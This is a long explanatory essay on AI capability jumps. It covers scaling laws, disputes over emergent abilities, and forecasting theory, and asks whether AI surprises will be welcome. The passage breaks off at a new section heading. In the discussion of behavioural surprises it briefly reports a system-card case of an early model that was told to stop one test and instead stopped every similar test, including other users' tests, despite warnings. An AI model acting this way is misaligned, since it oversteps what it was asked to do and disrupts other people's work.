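# Will Surprises from Superintelligent AI Be Mostly Welcome, and How Can We Plan for Sudden Jumps in Ability?

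## What counts as a capability jump and as a welcome surprise

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often find that a newly trained model can do things they neither planned nor expected. It is unclear whether this will continue as AI approaches and passes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who think it will continue disagree about whether the surprises will be mostly good, and about how anyone could prepare for an advance nobody predicted.

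GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, told a conference that OpenAI had not anticipated GPT-3's ability to speak Italian or write Python code. The company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) records these remarks, along with Amodei's worry that a developer could produce a model that is very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

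### Where unplanned abilities come from

A large model learns its skills in training rather than having engineers program them one by one. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up whatever grammar, facts or reasoning help it to predict. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this loss to computing power, data and model size. Developers can use it to forecast a model's loss before they build it, which is not the same as forecasting its skills.

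Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for the results of its actions or answers, for instance when a program it has written passes its tests. This adds to the model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries. It also affects what the model tends to do, and so its alignment, which is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers and users intend and value. No training run covers every situation a model will meet, so much depends on generalization, or how behavior learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training.

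Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, came close to the case Amodei had worried about, except that Anthropic's own tests found the ability before release. According to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic had made no special effort to make the model good at attacking computer systems. Yet within hours it wrote exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with twelve large technology and finance companies so they could repair flaws first.

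### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is an advance well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study, last substantially updated in 2020, of whether technologies improve smoothly or in leaps. In one line:

size of jump in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate

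If an index has been rising 10 points a year and is now 15 points above its trend, it is 1.5 years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts gives a larger example, in which progress has been two units a year, the last record was 600 units, and a new invention reaches 800 five years later. The trend would have reached 610 by then, so the invention is 190 units, or 95 years, ahead of schedule.

The researchers looked for gaps of at least ten years ("moderate") and at least a hundred ("large"), and then judged whether each was a clear break or only a wobble in a noisy record. A few of their results:

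| Development | What it improved | Jump, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new class of superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
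| AlexNet image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labeled wrongly | Under 10 |
| Best chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | Never above 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, 20 of which contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear. Such jumps supplied about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend, although the chance of one in any given year was about one in a thousand. These figures are best read as a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Only two of the trends were in AI, and both were smooth.

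Whether an advance counts as a jump depends a good deal on how the analyst projects the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve, which fit the earlier data better. The choice of metric matters too. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. An advance's importance is also a poor guide to whether it produced a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in progress at reducing American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived.

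Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump may mark the start of faster progress. One reason to watch for this in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI.

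Mythos Preview is a recent test case for the measure. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. A reader's comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's figures. Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. The jump is therefore 0.43 years, or roughly five months. The number in the article's title is larger because it uses the steepest of Anthropic's estimates of the speedup, 4.28 times the old rate, and includes the two months of progress that would have happened anyway. Multiplying 4.28 by the two months between releases gives 8.6 months.

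AI Impacts would not have recorded a five-month jump. But ten years of progress on this index would be 136 points, and developers have to plan on a much shorter scale. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out tests for capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it must add new safeguards. Anthropic, for example, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. In June 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

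The safety margin is the gap between the ability that triggers action and the ability that would be dangerous. Suppose a developer sets a margin of 5 points on an index that rises 13.6 points a year. If progress stays on trend, the developer has more than four months between reaching the trigger and reaching the dangerous level. A model that scores 5.8 points above trend can use up the whole margin in one release. Pacing, which means limiting the speed of AI development so that safeguards can keep up, is easier with some warning. Kaj Sotala argued in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that AI that could become powerful enough to take control before any human can react requires a very different approach from AI that improves gradually over decades.

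The early evidence leans against Mythos Preview having started a steeper trend. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model, which would make the jump a one-time effect of size. However, Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score is limited evidence of where the frontier was heading. Mythos 5 is a better test, and Anthropic found it on the expected trendline in automated AI research and only modestly above Mythos Preview at cyberattack tasks.

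A general index can also hide a leap in one skill. In the AI Impacts data, trends in product features such as size or firing rate averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe Mythos Preview's ability as a "step-change". The UK government's AI Security Institute found a "step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Some doubt even that, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests.

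### Whose surprise, and welcome to whom

A surprise is an outcome to which a stated forecast gave low probability. Because surprise depends on the forecaster, a jump need not surprise anyone. For example, an unpowered missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft in the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and Grace points out that someone who watched both trends could have predicted that the speed record for crossing the Atlantic would jump when rockets gained the range.

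Progress that stays on trend can also surprise people who had not looked at the trend, and even some who had. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk should change over time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he expected language models to improve fast but was still startled when he first used one of the new ones.

Surprises also differ in whether they concern a model's capability, its behavior or its effects on the world. GPT-3's websites were a surprise in capability. Surprises in behavior concern what a model does with the ability it already has. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* (2026) reproduces a case in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one test running on a server. The model stopped all similar tests, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Surprises in effects depend on who uses the AI and how quickly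 everyone else adapts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had repaired only about 1 percent of the flaws the model had found, according to 80,000 Hours. The number of break-ins that exploit these flaws depends on how fast software makers repair the rest. A forecaster could predict a model's test scores exactly and still be badly wrong about its behavior or its effects.

Developers and the public are surprised at different times. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use on February 24, 2026, according to hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's documentation. Outsiders received that documentation six weeks later, on April 7. This gap remains. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were alarmed by models the public had not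 seen. With GPT-3, the developer learned from users instead. A claim that nobody expected a capability therefore usually needs to specify who was surprised and when.

A surprise is welcome if it leaves the people affected better off than the forecast outcome would have, and unwelcome if it leaves them worse off. The comparison is with the forecast, not the present. A good treatment that arrives in 2032 is therefore an unwelcome surprise if doctors expected it in 2030. Similarly, if a wave of cyberattacks turns out half as bad as predicted, the surprise is welcome even though people have suffered harm.

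A jump in ability rarely affects everyone the same way. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is good news for a company that can repair its systems first, but bad news for a hospital that runs old software and learns of a flaw only when it is attacked. A welcome surprise can also look smaller in a later assessment. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* (2026) quotes the company's follow-up finding that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

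### Why a forecaster cannot expect to be wrong in one direction

Suppose someone predicts that AI will reach a certain level in June 2028, but adds that it will probably come sooner because AI always beats the forecasts. If they expect it, on average, to arrive before June, they should change their forecast to an earlier date now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gives the rule behind this its name and a short derivation. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. H must be true either together with E or without it, so

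P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the probability the forecaster assigns today. The right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster would hold after seeing the result, weighted by how likely each result is. The two are equal, so the average revision is zero. The same holds for forecasts of quantities such as arrival dates and test scores.

Statisticians call a series of forecasts with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) treats it as the standard for any forecast that changes as an event approaches, such as the home team's chance of winning as a basketball game goes on. Real forecasters can fail this standard, and so can AI models. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had language models reason about forecasting questions, contested moral claims and reviews of academic papers,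 then checked whether a model's starting belief predicted how its belief would change. It should not, but it often did, because the models tended to move further toward the side they already favored. On questions with known answers, models that did this more were less accurate.

He and colleagues also state the rule informally, saying that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a revision. That is too strong, as Carlsmith had shown with an election example. A reader who is 99 percent sure that a candidate has won is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence has a 99 percent chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1 percent chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero even though the direction is almost certain.

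Carlsmith applies the rule to his own record. He had once put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. These imply a risk of about 8 percent if such AI is built. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant when he saw such AI, so his 5 percent was already too low. The rule also limits how likely a forecaster should think a large increase in their estimate is. Someone who puts a risk at 1 percent should think there is at most a 50 percent chance that they will ever put it at 2 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance that they will ever put it at 10 percent.

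None of this guarantees that forecasters are right. A person who has guessed too low five times running probably has a faulty method and should raise the sixth guess. The rule also doesn't apply between people who know different things. An Anthropic employee who had used Mythos Preview in March 2026 could predict quite well which way outsiders would revise their views in April. A person can therefore consistently expect AI to keep surprising the public in one direction, but can't consistently expect their own best estimate to be off in one direction on average.

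A forecaster can consistently expect a system to arrive early in most cases without moving the forecast date. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that the system will arrive one month before the stated date and a 10 percent chance that it will arrive nine months after. The average error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the date needs no correction even though the system will probably arrive early. Yudkowsky describes the same balance for evidence, where a high chance of weak confirmation must be offset by a low chance of strong disproof.

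An outcome with a 90 percent chance is not strictly a surprise, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer who expects a new model to show a few useful skills out of hundreds of possible ones, each unlikely on its own, and who sees a small chance of a serious failure. That developer can consistently expect most surprises to be welcome. But if the forecast already counts all the good and harm the developer expects, the rare bad surprises must be larger than the common good ones. If nine in ten surprises are welcome, the tenth must be, on average, nine times as bad as each of the others is good.

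## The case that AI will keep surprising its developers

A forecaster whose errors average out to zero can still make very large ones. The argument that AI developers will keep making large ones goes back to Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic. They pointed out an odd combination. Developers can predict quite precisely how a model's overall error will fall as they spend more on training, but they cannot predict which particular things the model will be able to do. Other writers have since extended the argument, which now runs roughly like this:

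1. A model's total prediction error falls predictably as its developer adds computing power, data and size.
2. The total says little about when any one ability will appear.
3. A developer therefore finds out what a large new model can do only by training and testing it, which makes each large training run partly an experiment.
4. As AI takes over more of AI research, each experiment may cover a bigger step than the one before.

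If all of this is right, surprises should continue as systems approach superintelligence, and they may get larger. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others, and researchers have argued most about whether abilities appear without warning.

### Smooth totals and abrupt parts

The predictable half of the argument rests on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published the best-known ones in 2020. In the simplest version,

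L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues found that b was about 0.05 when model size and data grew in proportion, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations from curves of this kind across several orders of magnitude, and similar curves exist for images, video and mathematics.

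Ganguli and colleagues argue that companies build more large models because they can forecast the loss, which makes the investment less risky. Predictable overall loss therefore helps bring about more models with particular abilities that surprise people.

They give three examples of such abilities. The first is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which came in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 percent of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed 8 percent and the one with 175 billion managed 80 percent. Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, behaved similarly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent. All the versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. In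 the third example, a family of Google models roughly doubled its success rate on programming problems, from 6 to 13 percent, between the versions with 68 billion and 138 billion parameters. The rate had barely improved over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

These leaps are compatible with the smooth curve because any one task makes up a tiny share of the text a model learns to predict. Suppose one in every million word fragments in the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum. If the model's loss on those fragments falls from 5 to 0.1, it has gone from hopeless to nearly perfect at these sums, but its overall loss has fallen by only about 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

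Their paper describes another source of surprise. People can ask a language model anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone tries it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 solely for the game, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. In a small experiment, Ganguli and colleagues found that language models got better at recommending products as they grew, although nobody had set out to build a recommendation system. Developers could still be surprised in this way if every ability improved gradually, because they cannot track an ability they have not thought to test.

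### Whether sudden onsets are real

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples came from five families of models and included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Typically, performance stayed near chance as models grew tenfold or a hundredfold, then rose well above it.

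The flat stretch can be misleading. In one of their cases, models had to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design, later did better than chance.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these leaps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. A model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole 30-token answer right with probability p^30.

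| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 30 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

The middle column falls steadily. The last column hardly moves and then shoots up, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities, they found that more than 92 percent of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

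The explanation fits Ganguli and colleagues' addition example fairly well. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracy of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. That is still a large improvement, but a researcher who had plotted per-digit accuracy would have expected it. The explanation works less well for Gopher, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so errors cannot add up over a long string of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such tests hide gradual changes in the probability a model assigns to the right option.

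Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested that answer in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes and compared their performance with their pretraining loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and then it rose. This also happened when they used gradual scores, which suggests that some onsets are real. But models of different sizes crossed the threshold at about the same loss, so a developer that had found the threshold with one model could use it to forecast another.

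The scoring dispute also matters less for safety than it may seem, because real-world outcomes are often all or nothing too. An exploit either opens the computer or fails, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Someone who runs a hospital network gains little from knowing that the attacker's software improved gradually, token by token, before it worked.

A smooth underlying quantity helps a developer predict jumps in ability only if the developer can measure it precisely. Suppose a developer forecasts per-token accuracy of 0.97, give or take 0.02. For a 30-token answer, that range gives whole-answer success rates from 21 to 74 percent. For a 300-token answer, it gives rates from practically zero to 5 percent, and success reaches 74 percent only when per-token accuracy reaches 0.999. Longer tasks therefore need much more exact forecasts, and AI developers are now mostly interested in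 long tasks. Real models can notice and correct some of their errors, which makes success more likely than these figures suggest but adds another quantity to forecast.

### Predicting an onset in advance

Researchers have had some success at predicting particular abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it recorded a forecast of how well the model would solve a set of programming problems, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast was close for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. But the same report also describes a trend that GPT-4 reversed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out, but GPT-4 did very well.

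Researchers later looked for faint signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 such problems, the same as a model with no ability. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) measured such low success rates by letting small models try repeatedly until they succeeded, then used the rates to forecast how well a larger model would write code. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when the ability would appear without any. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

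A factor of four is useful, but the gap between one generation of models and the next can be larger. A more basic limit is that these methods require the researcher to already have a test for the ability. OpenAI could have used them to estimate when GPT-3's successors would be good at a known set of programming problems, but not to discover that it should check whether GPT-3 could build websites. The work on onsets therefore weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle, but most of the practical problem remains.

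### How much pretraining loss foretells

The best recent data on this question came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use the measure to compare their progress. OpenAI calculates the loss on a fixed set of internal code that it keeps out of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the test text. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity.

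The figures are easier to interpret when converted back into probabilities. The last column below is a geometric average, which corresponds to an average of logarithms.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
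| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The difference between GPT-4 and a model that produces new mathematics is thus a rise from 40 to 47 percent in the probability given to the correct next token of code. That difference is small for one token, but it compounds. Across 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about 10^65 times as high. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from those percentages that models would start solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.60.

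Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point when the figures came out, remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which value of the loss. The remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Nobody can check a claim about everyone on Earth, and Du and colleagues did show that thresholds in the loss can carry over from one model to another. But Pachocki's figures mostly support Yudkowsky. The labels for past values describe what OpenAI had already seen. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 gives a range for the loss but no list of abilities, so almost any impressive result would confirm it.

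OpenAI is also better placed than almost anyone to make such predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. If a developer could predict new skills from loss alone, OpenAI should by now be hard to surprise.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

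| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so losses can be compared within each company but not between them. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. That gain would have taken more than a year and a half at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against ranking models by loss, because it predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

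Pretraining loss was also a poor guide to progress from 2023 to late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released at either end of that period, had almost the same pretraining loss, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

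Forecasters can partly solve this problem by using more information. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula based on the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their scores on the Epoch index. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half the pace of the best open models overall.

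This is good evidence that broad ability is predictable, at least within a year or so and among similar models. It is weaker evidence about particular abilities, because a general index, like the total loss, can change smoothly even when one skill jumps.

### Whether the total itself is predictable

The claim that pretraining loss falls smoothly now looks less secure too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. By late November, nine months after the break, the new line was about 0.10 below the old trend. By AI Impacts' measure of jumps, that gap equals about four and a half years of progress at the old rate, although it built up over several models.

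Part of this could be an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so losses from before and after the change may not be comparable. Ord also worries that recent models do unusually well on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov's results count against this explanation. In the open models, loss on code, web pages and other text moved closely together, and using one rather than another hardly changed the results. If OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, the switch cannot explain a break in 2026.

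The acceleration, if real, is consistent with the scaling laws. A scaling law predicts the loss that a given method will reach with a given amount of computing power. It doesn't predict how much computing power a company will buy or when its researchers will find a better method. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That chart would show whether OpenAI moved further along its old curve, which it could have predicted, or onto a better one, which would have been harder to foresee. Pachocki hints at an answer when he writes that a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Developers have no fitted curve for predicting when they will make such advances.

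The new rate would leave people much less time to prepare. Getting from a loss of 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities would take about five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

### Training runs as experiments

In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki compares OpenAI's large training runs to experiments that nobody can fully understand, and says the results often surprise the people who run them. He also recalls a night in mid-2023 when the first results from a project called RLSlow convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They stayed at the office that night, trying to absorb the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than people.

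Pachocki's testimony deserves some weight because he can see the smaller models, the internal forecasts and the results. It would deserve more if OpenAI published the predictions it made before each run. People remember startling results better than the many that matched expectations, and an executive arguing for caution has a reason to emphasize the startling ones.

The result of a training run doesn't arrive all at once, so calling the run an experiment can mislead. A large run takes weeks or months, and the developer can save and test copies of the model along the way. An ability that seems to jump between two released models may have improved gradually across those copies. Testing them gives developers an advantage over the public and makes some surprises avoidable, but only for the abilities they test. Developers must also test again whenever reinforcement learning changes what a model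 can do, using tests that are still hard enough to tell the copies apart.

Tests of that kind are becoming scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter most for AI research are rising quickly in public models and getting harder to measure. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. To extend such a measure, evaluators need tasks that the best models still fail, and they have to time people doing the same tasks. This is quick for ten-minute tasks and very slow for two-week tasks. If only five tasks in a test are hard enough to separate two models, one lucky success moves the score on those tasks by 20 percentage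 points.

If measurement falls behind ability, a developer can't forecast what its model will be able to do, and may not know what it can do even after training, as happened with GPT-3's ability to build websites. More surprises would then come after release, when they are harder to contain.

### Automated research and the size of the steps

The argument that surprises will grow depends on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. OpenAI has published the most figures on this. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026),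 OpenAI's agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision, do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work.

A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration*, estimated that in October the agents finished 46 percent of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

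None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, presumably the ones they expect to go well. Three days of agent work may also be worth much less than three days of a researcher's time. OpenAI says that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace will probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

The arithmetic of bottlenecks gives a reason for caution in both directions. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

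overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose AI does its share of research ten times faster than people would. If it does half of the work, research goes only 1.8 times faster overall, because the other half takes as long as before. If it does 90 percent, research goes 5.3 times faster. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when AI learns to do the last few tasks that still need people. An outsider who saw only modest speedups for a long time could easily conclude that the effect was small shortly before it grew large. The differences in success rates between tasks suggest that OpenAI is still at an early stage, where people's work on the hardest tasks limits the overall speed.

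Evidence from Anthropic is harder to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. If the people closest to the work cannot agree on how much AI is speeding it up now, they are unlikely to forecast next year's speedup well.

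Faster research makes each step in ability larger if developers keep releasing or testing models at the same intervals. At 13.6 points a year, with a new model every four months, the average step is about 4.5 points. If research doubles in speed, the average step becomes about 9 points, nearly twice the 5-point safety margin in the earlier example. Each new model would then have more abilities that nobody had tested at the previous level.

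However, a larger step is not necessarily a larger surprise. A developer that knows its research has doubled in speed can forecast a step of 9 points. The claim that surprises will grow depends on developers misjudging their own speed or on larger steps containing more abilities that nobody thought to test. METR's experience at Anthropic offers some evidence that developers will misjudge their speed. It is plausible that larger steps will contain more untested abilities, but there is little direct evidence for this.

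Automated research could also make forecasting easier. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments, and some of those could be tests on small models like the ones Snell and colleagues used. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalizes and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, developers may build several more models before they have the theory they need to predict them. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years, which would leave little time to develop that theory.

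The smooth curves give one more reason to expect surprises at high levels of ability. Pretraining loss cannot fall forever, because no model can perfectly predict what comes next in a text. Ganguli and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly where the loss will reach its floor, and that important abilities may well appear as models approach it. A developer near the floor would see the loss fall by smaller and smaller amounts and could wrongly conclude that little was changing.

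### What would settle whether abilities can be predicted

Much of this disagreement persists because developers rarely publish a forecast before they train a model. Forecasters outside the companies have a track record on dates and test scores, but only a developer can say what it expected from a particular training run. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability shows that such forecasts are possible. A better one would cover many abilities, including dangerous ones, and give a probability for each.

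Suppose a developer lists 100 abilities that its current model lacks and gives each a 10 percent chance of appearing in the next one. The probabilities were sound if about ten appear, but if 30 do, the developer's method understates progress. The forecast should also beat a simpler one, such as Ivanov's formula using only the loss and the date; otherwise the developer's inside knowledge adds nothing. Making one forecast before pretraining and another before reinforcement learning would help, because Kaplan's comparisons suggest that the two stages fail in different ways.

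Testing from a list covers only the abilities someone thought to include. To cover the rest, outside testers would need to search the finished model for important abilities and record how many were missing from the list. If the searches kept finding very few missing abilities, across several generations of models and at least one change of training method, then the claim that specific abilities do not follow from anything measurable would be wrong for practical purposes. If they kept finding many, better forecasts of known abilities would not be enough to protect anyone.

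OpenAI could state now which abilities it expects in Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, how likely each one is and how it will test for them. If progress continues at its recent rate, OpenAI could learn before the end of 2027 whether those predictions were right.

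## The case that progress is gradual and can be forecast

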